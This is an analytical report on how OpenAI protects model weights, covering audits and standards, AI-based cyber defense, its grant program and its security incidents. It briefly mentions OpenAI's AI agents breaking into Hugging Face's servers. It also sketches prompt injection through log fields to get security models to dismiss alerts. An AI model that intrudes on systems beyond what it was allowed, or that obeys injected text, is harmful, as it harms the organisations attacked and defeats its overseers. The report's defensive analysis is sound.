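*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) gives high priority to two tasks that concern model weights. The first is to store weights so that only authorized people and programs can reach them. The paper recommends allowing only indirect access and suggests that developers consider preventing all human access. The second is to protect weights from theft and tampering through continuous monitoring and further measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by several people and air-gapped environments.

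This advice is much closer to OpenAI's concerns than the criteria for a SOC 2 report are, but companies don't have to follow it. Booth and colleagues call the supplement a starting point and "not a checklist", and NIST does not certify companies against it. A buyer and a developer can agree in a contract on who will carry out each task and how they will attest to it, but no public register lists the companies that have done so. Nine months after the supplement was published, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still stated only that it "may" provide a framework.

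The guide covers model development, including training and evaluation, but not deployment or operation. It therefore applies to research clusters, for which OpenAI lists no certificate, but not to the machines that serve ChatGPT. It is written for organizations that develop models, build software with them or buy that software. It is not meant for companies that only rent out data centers, so it does not provide the infrastructure audits OpenAI wanted.

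NIST has also started adapting its broader security guides to AI. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" that adjust its main catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI, including AI development. That December it released a preliminary draft profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Both projects offer guidance but no certification.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

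The Cloud Security Alliance went further and built a certification program. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), released in July 2025, had 243 controls in 18 areas and separate guidelines for model developers, cloud providers and others. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 controls, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

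The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains the 13 controls in the area called model security. Several deal with tampering. Developers must recalculate the hash of a model's files at least once a year or whenever the model changes hands, to detect any alterations. They must also sign models cryptographically, and whoever loads or receives a model must verify the signature. Another control calls for file formats such as SafeTensors, which stores a model's numbers without any program code that could carry an attack.

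A bank that downloads a model can check its hash and signature to confirm that nobody has altered it. These checks would not reveal a theft, because copying a file changes neither. Protection against theft depends more on the matrix's general controls for access, encryption and logging, which are necessary but resemble what a good SOC 2 audit already covers.

Companies use STAR for AI, a program the Alliance launched in October 2025, to show that they meet the matrix's requirements. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls and can have software score the answers. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced Level 2 that November and named Microsoft and Zendesk, a maker of customer service software, as the first to achieve it.

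That early version of Level 2 required only an ISO 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. An outside auditor had therefore examined how the company managed AI, but the program relied on software to score its answers about the matrix's controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now describes routes in which independent assessors extend an ISO 27001, ISO 42001 or SOC 2 audit to cover the matrix. This is an improvement because someone outside the company has to examine the actual controls.

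OpenAI helped lead the initiative but does not appear to have taken up its AI program. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) shows a Level 1 self-assessment against the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services, but no AI questionnaire. The listing dates from April 2024, a month before OpenAI's post, and OpenAI updated it in June 2025. OpenAI's security page describes these products as "evaluated by" the registry, which overstates a self-assessment.

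### Legal requirements in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define a security goal that names the kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. A developer can set a higher goal, but the code does not explicitly require every signatory to withstand attacks by a state.

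California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not set a minimum level of security or require an outside audit.

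OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets both sets of rules. Its security measures include staff screening, rate limits on access to unreleased models, and inspections of the buildings that host them. The framework lists insider threats but does not specify which outside attackers these measures should stop. The public document is only a summary for the purposes of the European code, so the full version may specify them. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once a year, but it will do so itself.

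These rules give a company a reason to be careful about what it promises. They may also encourage vague promises, because a regulator can more easily prove that a company broke a rule requiring two approvals than that its monitoring was not "continuous".

### Standards for infrastructure providers

OpenAI wanted evidence about the companies that host its models, and most of the new standards are for the companies that develop them:

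| Standard | Written for | Compulsory? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Companies of any kind | No, but customers often require them | Yes |
| ISO 42001 | Organizations that develop, provide or use AI | No | Yes, of the management system |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Developers and buyers of models and AI software | No | None built in |
| AI Controls Matrix | Developers, cloud providers and AI customers, with separate guidelines | No | Optional, through STAR for AI Level 2 |
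| EU code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models | No, but it helps them comply with a binding law | Supervision by the European Commission |
| SB 53 | Large AI developers | Yes | Enforcement by California's attorney general |

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is the closest match to OpenAI's request. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) gives auditors procedures for examining companies that supply infrastructure for AI systems. A developer could require an audit based on these guidelines in its next cloud contract. NIST's draft on AI data centers is also relevant to providers, but only for the computing environment.

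The AI Act makes the developer responsible for the model's physical security even when another company owns the building, so the developer has to pass that duty on by contract. Several companies host OpenAI's work, and a common standard would save OpenAI from negotiating different controls with each one.

### Whether audits are worth having

Audits make providers easier to compare. If auditors have tested the same controls at two cloud companies, a developer can read the exceptions in each report and ask about the differences. A contract can require a new report every year and let the developer leave if the provider fails the audit. Without an audit, the developer has to rely on the provider's description of its own security and may learn only after a theft that the description was wrong.

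Audits also cover things that machines can't attest to. A GPU can sign a report of the firmware it has loaded, but it can't show that the provider screens its technicians or that someone watches the cameras at night. To confirm these, a developer needs someone to visit the site and check the records.

One objection to audits is that companies learn to satisfy the checklist. A provider that needs to pass an audit in June will spend money on the controls the auditor tests, even if an attacker would more likely get in through a management network that the audit doesn't cover. Audits are also slow to reveal failures. If a control fails in July 2026, just after the period covered by OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report, the failure might not appear until the next report in 2027.

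The narrow scope of audits is a more serious problem. OpenAI, for example, already had SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates for its products when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026. Many of the later repairs were to research systems, which the published certificates do not list. OpenAI then said it was raising security standards for the environments where it trains and tests models. Those standards are internal, so the public still has no independent report on whether OpenAI meets them.

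The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports too many failures may lose the client to a more lenient firm. Accreditation and the threat of lawsuits limit this pressure, but they work best when outsiders can discover that an audit was poor, and a theft of model weights that would expose a poor audit may stay secret for years.

A customer as large as OpenAI could avoid part of this problem by choosing and paying its cloud providers' auditor itself. It could also ask for a test that ordinary certification does not require, in which hired attackers try to steal a dummy file the size of a real model from the provider's data center. The result would be better evidence of the safety of OpenAI's weights than another certificate, but only if the provider let the attackers use a spy agency's methods.

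## AI for cyber defense and the Cybersecurity Grant Program

OpenAI's fifth measure is to use AI models for security work that defenders lack the staff or speed to do. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that AI could "level the playing field between attackers and defenders". It said defenders were behind because they struggle to analyze all the signals that might reveal an attack, and because many organizations can't afford a sophisticated security program.

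Only the first reason applies to OpenAI, which can afford a large security team. The company has since used AI to defend its own systems, but it has put much more publicity and money into selling defensive tools or giving them away. Those tools protect model weights only indirectly, for example by fixing flaws in software that OpenAI and its suppliers also use.

### Reading security logs

Computers in a large company record logins, network connections and the programs they start. Security software scans these records, called telemetry, and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. By mid-2024 OpenAI was using its models to analyze telemetry that human analysts could not have reviewed, and to suggest narrower permissions in AccessManager.

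Most security alerts are false, so the main problem is sorting them. Suppose a company's software raises 20,000 alerts a day, of which two come from real intrusions. If each takes ten minutes to check, the company would need more than 400 analysts. If a model first dismissed 99% of the false alerts and passed on 95% of the real ones, about 200 a day would remain, which five analysts could check.

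The model in this example would also dismiss one real alert in 20. An intruder usually sets off several alerts, so the analysts may well see another one, unless the model makes the same mistake each time. An attacker can try to cause such mistakes through the logs, which contain text that outsiders choose. For example, an attacker could fill in the username field on a login page with an instruction to treat the log entry as harmless. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows commands contained in text it is supposed to analyze.

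In March 2025 OpenAI said that "AI-driven security agents" were helping its staff detect and respond to threats, supplementing conventional methods, but it gave no figures. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026 that AI triaged almost all of the company's initial security alerts before people saw them. OpenAI was also connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses, while people remained responsible for the highest-impact decisions.

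Brockman's statement shows how widely OpenAI uses AI for this work, but not how well the AI performs. Useful measures would be the share of simulated intrusions that the models catch, or how often they dismiss an alert that a person would have pursued. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research infrastructure more than a year after the company first described its security agents. Brockman concluded that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks.

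He advises other companies to start with old alerts that staff have already resolved and to give the model read-only access to the logs. The model can then recommend what to do with new alerts while a person makes every decision. He recommends letting it close narrowly defined kinds of false alarm by itself only after that.

### Finding and fixing flaws in software

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for flaws in code. According to Axios' *OpenAI's new agent hunts software bugs like a human* (2025), Aardvark reads the code and reasons about what could go wrong, rather than using fuzzing, a common method in which security researchers feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. It tests each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, ranks its severity and proposes a fix, which a person has to verify and install.

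Aardvark had a 92% success rate on collections of code with known flaws, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI wants your next security researcher to be a bot*. This is a good score for finding flaws, but it doesn't measure false alarms, which matter because a tool that flagged every line would find every flaw and still be useless.

OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security in March 2026. Over the previous 30 days, it had scanned more than 1.2 million commits, or saved changes to code, for outside users. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or roughly one for every 100 commits. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI said it had cut false positives by more than half during testing, but without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether most of the remaining findings were real. Fourteen flaws it had found had by then received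 numbers in the public CVE catalog, which makes them easier to check. They were in open-source projects such as the Chromium web browser and OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and a tool that sends them thousands of unchecked vulnerability reports can make their work harder. In June 2026 OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Trail of Bits engineers check the AI's findings before maintainers see them and help write and test the fixes.

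By November the effort covered 65 projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458, or about 69%. That is a strong result because maintainers know the code and have no obligation to take a bad fix. But they accepted only about one patch for every four issues. Some of the remaining issues may be false or duplicates, since OpenAI describes them as findings for validation, and others may still be waiting for a fix.

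OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, which explains how companies can automate this work, lists other causes of delay. Duplicate reports hide the urgent ones, findings wait because nobody knows who owns the affected code, and the team that receives a report repeats the investigation. OpenAI proposes using agents for these steps too. A company that only speeds up discovery will mostly get a longer list of known flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

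Repairing flaws in the open-source software that serves a model could help protect the model's weights, since such flaws can expose them even on an attested machine.

### Giving defenders the models first

The skills needed to find and fix a flaw overlap with those needed to exploit it. In capture-the-flag challenges, where players break into practice systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability. A model at that level could, for example, develop a working attack on a well-defended system using a previously unknown flaw.

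Filtering requests can't fully separate defense from attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code." Either a programmer preparing to release a product or a thief with stolen code might ask this. Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI began testing in February 2026, therefore considers who is asking. Users OpenAI trusts get models with fewer restrictions for security work, though they still may not create malware, steal data or test systems without permission.

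By April the participants included JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, NVIDIA, Oracle and the security company CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI also gave a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI. Large banks and security companies protect systems that many people use, but they already had good security teams. At that stage, the program did little for the organizations OpenAI had described in 2024 as priced out of meaningful defense.

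In May 2026, OpenAI unveiled Daybreak, which combines its cyber models, Codex Security and the access program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. Daybreak Blue handles common defensive work with OpenAI's main models. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive tasks. By September there were about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces.

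In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access for smaller organizations, which it wanted them to use within six months. Water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers have priority. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had already offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. OpenAI says they used this support to check code and confirm fixes while water service continued.

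Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is "credit against OpenAI’s own products". OpenAI sets the prices of those products, so its cost could be much lower than $1 billion, and recipients may become paying customers when the credit runs out. A small water utility also needs someone who can install a fix without stopping the pumps. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports state and local governments, to provide training and hands-on help. For a utility with no security staff, this help is probably worth more than the credit.

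Restricting the best models to defenders gives them only a temporary lead. Brockman wrote that several companies had released open-weight models whose cyber abilities were a few months behind those of the leading models. Anyone can download such a model and run it without OpenAI's checks. OpenAI calls the period before attackers catch up the "defender's window".

### How attackers have used AI

In late August, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter published by OpenAI and signed by it and more than 150 other organizations, predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

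The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks coordinate AI agents that search a target for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Developers originally built them for red teaming, or testing a system's defenses by attacking it with permission. The most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. Such tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run at scale.

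But the NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks. Its examples included a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, mistakes that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can find in minutes. Good security practice would have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen. The tools also generated enough network noise for defenders to detect them easily, although future versions may be stealthier.

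The NCSC's finding supports part of OpenAI's case, because a model can find a forgotten key as easily for its owner as for an attacker. When Brockman asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Many were probably not exploitable by themselves, and a simple website is an easy test, but this is the sort of routine work that organizations neglect when short of staff. The finding also means that an organization can stop most current attacks with conventional methods, without waiting for AI.

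Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that defenders can use AI as freely as attackers. In September, he argued that attackers get a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or it doesn't (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Automated tools do well at tasks with such a signal. Defenders lack one, since a quiet week may mean that their controls worked or that nobody attacked.

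Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. A failed attack may cost only the money spent running the model, while a defender's bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each important action, which slows the defense down. Chismon proposed judging automated actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, a model can safely summarize threat reports, but it should not isolate a whole data center on its own.

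Chismon's argument is stronger for responding to attacks on live systems than for finding flaws before release, where a developer can test a patch on a separate copy and often get a clear result. OpenAI's best evidence comes from finding flaws before release. Brockman also concedes much of Chismon's point with his rule that people keep the highest-impact decisions.

The pace of repair is also encouraging. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to figures from the NCSC's chief executive in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws vendors were finding. The NCSC later reported more attacks, which is consistent with this if most of them used old weaknesses that the victims had never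 fixed.

The NCSC's judgment about good practice may not hold for long. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The agency advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the Internet and install patches within hours. A patch can't stop an attack on a flaw that only the attacker has found, so models that can find such flaws make isolation and other barriers more important.

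The NCSC's reassurance also has limited relevance to the theft of model weights, because it covers attacks on many organizations, most of which are easier targets than an AI developer. A state that wants a leading model can combine AI with human spies and undisclosed vulnerabilities, and can spend months on the attempt. AI that reads every log could help OpenAI notice such an intruder, but OpenAI has published no test of its models against one.

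### The grant program's beginnings

OpenAI funded outside work on these problems through its Cybersecurity Grant Program. It launched the $1 million program in 2023, the year before its infrastructure post. According to the launch page, OpenAI would award support in increments of $10,000, as money, API credits or an equivalent. It strongly preferred practical uses of AI in defense, gave priority to applicants with a plan for sharing their work with the public, and excluded offensive security projects.

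The grant program's launch page suggested 16 projects. Most involved using AI for security tasks, such as sorting incidents, patching flaws or setting traps for attackers. One was to "develop or improve confidential compute on GPUs", so OpenAI was looking for help with what became its first measure well before May 2024. In the May post, OpenAI invited applications on any of the concepts described there, which covered all six measures.

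The grants were too small for much of that agenda. At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU per hour used earlier, $10,000 would rent a server with eight GPUs for about 17 days. That is enough to test software on existing chips or measure the overhead of encryption, but not to design an accelerator or build a secure data center. A university group could also use a small grant to support work it was already doing.

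OpenAI had received over 600 grant applications by June 2024. By March 2025 it had reviewed over a thousand and funded 28 projects, or fewer than 3%. If it spent the original $1 million on them, the average grant was about $36,000, but it has not published the individual amounts. The low acceptance rate is weak evidence about the quality of the applications, since a fund of this size could have supported at most 100 grants.

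### Eight projects from the first year

OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes eight of the program's projects. In one, David Wagner's group at the University of California, Berkeley, was developing defenses against prompt injection and working with OpenAI to make its models more trustworthy. This research matters equally for AI agents that read email or websites and for models that read security logs, because an attacker may have written some of the text.

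Some academic projects aimed to automate security work. At Boston University, Saad Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini and Ayse Coskun worked on making language models better at finding and fixing flaws in code, a task for which OpenAI later used Aardvark. Alvaro Cardenas's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was designing agents that respond to network intruders on their own. The group planned to compare agents built on general-purpose models with ones trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and to study how the two could work together. Its work addresses Chismon's problem of deciding which defensive actions a machine can safely take.

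The third, from Stephen Moskal, Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly at MIT, used language models to automate red teaming. Their system planned an action, carried it out and reported the result before planning the next. They also tested agents on capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI apparently counted this as defensive because the purpose was to test security, though an attacker could use a very similar program. The ban on offensive projects therefore depended more on an applicant's purpose than on the technique.

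CoGuard, a company cofounded by Albert Heinle, used AI to find software configuration mistakes, which become more likely when programs are connected to networks and clusters. Adam Breuer's laboratory at Dartmouth worked on defenses that stop attackers from querying a model to reconstruct its private training data, and that don't make the model less accurate or slower to train. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro created a workshop and free tools to teach journalists, atrocity investigators and students how to use language models.

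OpenAI mostly describes the aims of these seven projects. Its June 2024 post gives no measured improvement for any of them. In a March 2025 update, OpenAI credited the program with "critical insights" into prompt injection, secure code generation and autonomous defense, but named no grantee or finding. Academic research often takes more than a year to produce results, so it was early to expect much. Still, the public cannot tell from OpenAI's accounts which grants worked.

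### Mithril Security's enclaves

The eighth project, by Mithril Security, is the only one that directly addresses trusted computing. Mithril built a proof of concept for running AI models on GPUs inside "secure enclaves" based on trusted platform modules (TPMs). It was meant to let customers send data to an AI provider without exposing it to anyone, including the provider's administrators.

In a design like this, the model runs on the ordinary processor and GPU, and the TPM vouches for the software around it through a measured boot like the H100's. As each component loads, the TPM receives its hash, m, and updates a register, r, with a hash function, H:

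r_new = H(r_old ‖ m)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two values. Software can add to the register this way but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. The TPM signs the final value, and the customer's software checks it before sending encrypted data, as it would check an H100's attestation report.

With a TPM, the protection comes from the software it has measured, which must not let administrators log in or copy data. The TPM does not encrypt the processor's memory or block the host from accessing the GPU's memory, so someone who can read the machine's memory from outside that software, through a hypervisor or a hardware probe, can still see the data. In a cloud, the provider often implements the TPM in its own software, so the customer must also trust the provider.

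The approach therefore suits customers who worry about the AI company's staff better than those who worry about the cloud provider. It also doesn't require the GPU to have a confidential mode, which made many more machines usable in 2023, when few customers could use the H100's confidential mode.

A developer's key service could use the same check before releasing the key to a model's weights. This would stop an administrator from starting an altered serving program. It would not stop a cloud engineer who controls the hypervisor, or prove the accelerator's identity. Mithril's project was therefore closer to OpenAI's later Private Inference service, which protects customers' data from OpenAI, than to a defense against weight theft.

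The Mithril grant funded only a prototype, but others can examine and reuse it. Mithril published the code on GitHub and explained the architecture in a white paper, so outsiders can check both for mistakes.

### Where the money went next

In March 2025 OpenAI announced five priorities for new grants: patching software, model privacy, detecting and responding to advanced attackers, connecting AI with security tools, and making AI agents resistant to attack. It defined model privacy as preventing models from exposing their private training data, which does not include protecting their weights. OpenAI did not mention accelerators, network or tenant isolation, or data centers in any of the five. Better detection of advanced attackers would help to protect weights, as it would any other secret.

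OpenAI also introduced microgrants of API credits for quick experiments. In February 2026 it committed $10 million in credits through the program, ten times the original fund, and sought teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The program would now focus on "large-scale deployment of our models", according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a third-party listing. The first recipients were Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which combine OpenAI's models with human experts.

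These companies can probably turn credits into repaired software faster than a university could. But credits pay only for using OpenAI's models, not for the H100 a researcher would need to attack the chip's confidential mode or the workshop needed to test a tamper sensor. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* still lets people request a full research grant instead of credits, so such projects are possible. However, the form asks for ideas "at the intersection of AI and security" and still excludes offensive work, which could discourage someone who wants to break a trusted execution environment to improve it.

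The table compares the program's published topics with the first five infrastructure measures.

| Measure | Ideas suggested in 2023 | Projects described in June 2024 | Priorities in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing | Confidential computing on GPUs | Mithril Security | None |
| Network and tenant isolation | None | CoGuard, indirectly | None |
| Data center security | None | None | None |
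| AI-specific audits | Using AI to compare controls with compliance rules | None | None |
| AI for cyber defense | Most of the list | Boston University, Santa Cruz, MIT and CoGuard | Patching, detection and response, tool integration |

The grants thus served the fifth measure fairly well but did very little for the four that concern the machines and buildings holding the weights. OpenAI has not publicly described the other 20 or so projects it had funded by March 2025, and some may have involved hardware. Even Mithril's grant is weak evidence that the infrastructure post attracted such research. OpenAI reported the finished prototype only seven weeks after publishing the post, so Mithril had almost certainly started work before the post appeared.

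This may be because OpenAI has models to give away but no spare chips, and because NVIDIA or Microsoft can do more to secure an accelerator or a cloud network than a grantee with $10,000. But independent researchers found most of the published flaws in trusted hardware, often with cheap equipment. DDRop's parts cost $159, so even a single $10,000 grant could have paid for a lot of similar research if OpenAI had asked for it.

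## Resilience, redundancy and research

OpenAI's sixth measure is about how the other five work together. "There are no flawless systems", OpenAI wrote, so a developer should assume that any single control will fail and arrange the others to keep the weights safe. It also asked for staff with enough practice to stop an attack in progress, and for research on how to get around its own proposals, of which academic attacks on TEEs are an example.

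### How layers combine

Three mediocre security controls can together provide strong protection if they are independent. For example, if a thief had to get past three independent layers that each stopped 90% of attempts, one attempt in ten would get past the first layer, one in a hundred would get past the first two, and one in a thousand, or 0.1%, would get past all three.

"Independent" here means that beating one layer does not help with the next. Now add a 2% chance that the thief finds a single weakness that defeats all three layers, such as a stolen administrator account. The share of attempts that succeed is

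P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^n

where s is the chance of the shared weakness, d is the share of attempts that each layer stops, and n is the number of layers. With these figures, P is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is 21 times the original risk, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness.

| Layers | Each layer stops | Chance of a shared weakness | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
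| 3 | 90% | None | 0.1% |
| 3 | 90% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 90% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 90% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 70% | 2% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 70% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 70% | 1% | 3.7% |

When the layers are good, adding a fourth barely reduces the risk, while halving the chance of a shared weakness nearly halves it. P cannot fall below s, however many layers the developer adds. In the last three rows, where each layer stops only 70% of attempts, adding a fourth layer reduces the risk more than halving the chance of a shared weakness. A developer should therefore fix any sloppy access controls first, and look for weaknesses they share once the controls are decent.

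Nobody can measure whether a control stops 90% of a spy agency's attempts, so the formula can help set priorities but can't give a reliable forecast. It probably underestimates the risk, because a thief who knows of a weakness shared by several controls will exploit it. Thieves can also try repeatedly. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 5%, rising to about 65% if each has a 2.1% chance. This is one reason to practice catching intruders, since catching a thief early prevents further attempts.

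Redundancy helps keep model weights secret only if it means adding barriers around the same weights. Extra copies of the weights keep a service running after a failure but give a thief more targets.

### What the six measures share

A developer can find shared weaknesses by listing every account, person and company able to turn off each control, then looking for names that appear on several lists. OpenAI did not do this in its May 2024 post, which treats the measures separately until the last one, but at least four names would appear on more than one list.

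| Shared element | Controls that depend on it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Attestation, memory isolation and GPU identity | A barrier that does not rely on the chip, such as a cap on outgoing data |
| Identity system | Access to storage, the key service's policy, firewall rules and security alerts | Separate logins and administrators for the most important controls |
| Cloud provider | Hypervisor, internal network, building and sometimes attestation | A key service that the provider does not run |
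| People who approve code | Serving program, network settings and access software | Different reviewers for each, and reproducible builds |

The identity system is probably the most dangerous of the four. An intruder who can edit the key service's policy can obtain the key, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned. If the same account can also add an address to the list of permitted destinations and silence alerts, the intruder can send the weights out and delay detection.

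Requiring two approvals helps only if an intruder can't fake the second one. Someone who controls the identity system may be able to log in as both approvers, in which case the two-person rule fails along with the password check. In June 2024 OpenAI relied on Microsoft for both identity and cloud services, so one company supplied two of the four elements.

AI could become a fifth shared element. OpenAI already uses it to triage security alerts. If the same model also reviewed code, an attacker who found text that misled it might be able to get a harmful change through review and then have the resulting alert dismissed.

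Separation adds work and risk, because staff have to maintain each additional login system, and attackers can easily get in through an old one that everyone has forgotten. The chip maker is even harder to do without. Buying from two makers does not help if each maker's chips hold a full copy of the model.

### Security incidents since 2023

OpenAI's known security incidents give some idea of which layers fail in practice. No account of the incidents below reports a theft of model weights.

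In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. The forum's controls failed, but its separation from the more sensitive systems held. The loss may still have mattered, since a rival can learn from a design without the weights.

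OpenAI told its employees about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, according to Fortune (2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The public learned of the intrusion from journalists more than a year later. Other incidents may therefore be missing from any list like this one.

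In November 2025, an attacker breached Mixpanel, which supplied software that measured how people used the website for OpenAI's API. The attacker exported data that included customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that the attacker did not enter OpenAI's systems or obtain chats, passwords or API keys. The supplier's security failed, and OpenAI could have limited the damage only by sending Mixpanel less data. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider reviews of its other suppliers. Mixpanel had no access to model weights, so the breach is weak evidence about how well OpenAI protects them.

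Two attacks in 2026 came closer to OpenAI's development work. In March, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, an open-source library. Experts blamed North Korean hackers, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. An automated OpenAI process downloaded and ran one of these versions while it had access to the certificate that identifies OpenAI's Mac apps as genuine.

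OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) traces this to a configuration mistake. The process identified code by a label that could be moved to different code, rather than by a fixed version, and had no waiting period for new packages. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order of the process's steps, but replaced it anyway.

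OpenAI then sped up its rollout of controls against such attacks, including a waiting period for new packages. But two employees' devices had not yet received the new settings when malware reached them through another library, TanStack. The attackers took a limited number of credentials from code repositories that the two employees could access, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The same repositories held certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials or taken its intellectual property.

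In the TanStack case, limits on each employee's access contained the damage. Fake Mac apps also faced a second barrier, because macOS checks for notarization, a separate approval from Apple, as well as the developer's certificate. After OpenAI arranged to block new notarizations under the old certificate, macOS would by default have refused a fake app signed with it. This layer is fairly independent because Apple operates it. A developer's own serving program may have no such outside check on its build output.

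### From a help forum to internal code

The clearest example of a shared weakness is a break-in by friendly researchers from the security company Hacktron. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe how they got from OpenAI's public help forum to its internal code in July 2026. They first took over the forum's server through a flaw in its image-processing software. They then used a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets people use one account for several services, to get into the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including several employees.

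One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to the company's code repositories. The researchers used it to propose a harmless change in OpenAI's main internal repository, and then stopped. They avoided reading anything sensitive, and they do not mention model weights. A proposed change normally needs approval before it takes effect, so they proved that they could get in but not that they could alter OpenAI's software.

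The forum, ChatGPT and the code repositories were separate systems, but a single login connected them. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) argues that a community forum account should never give access to an employee's work tools. This is right, and it also applies to other connections made for convenience. If an employee links a coding assistant to email and code repositories, anyone who takes over the assistant's account can get into those too.

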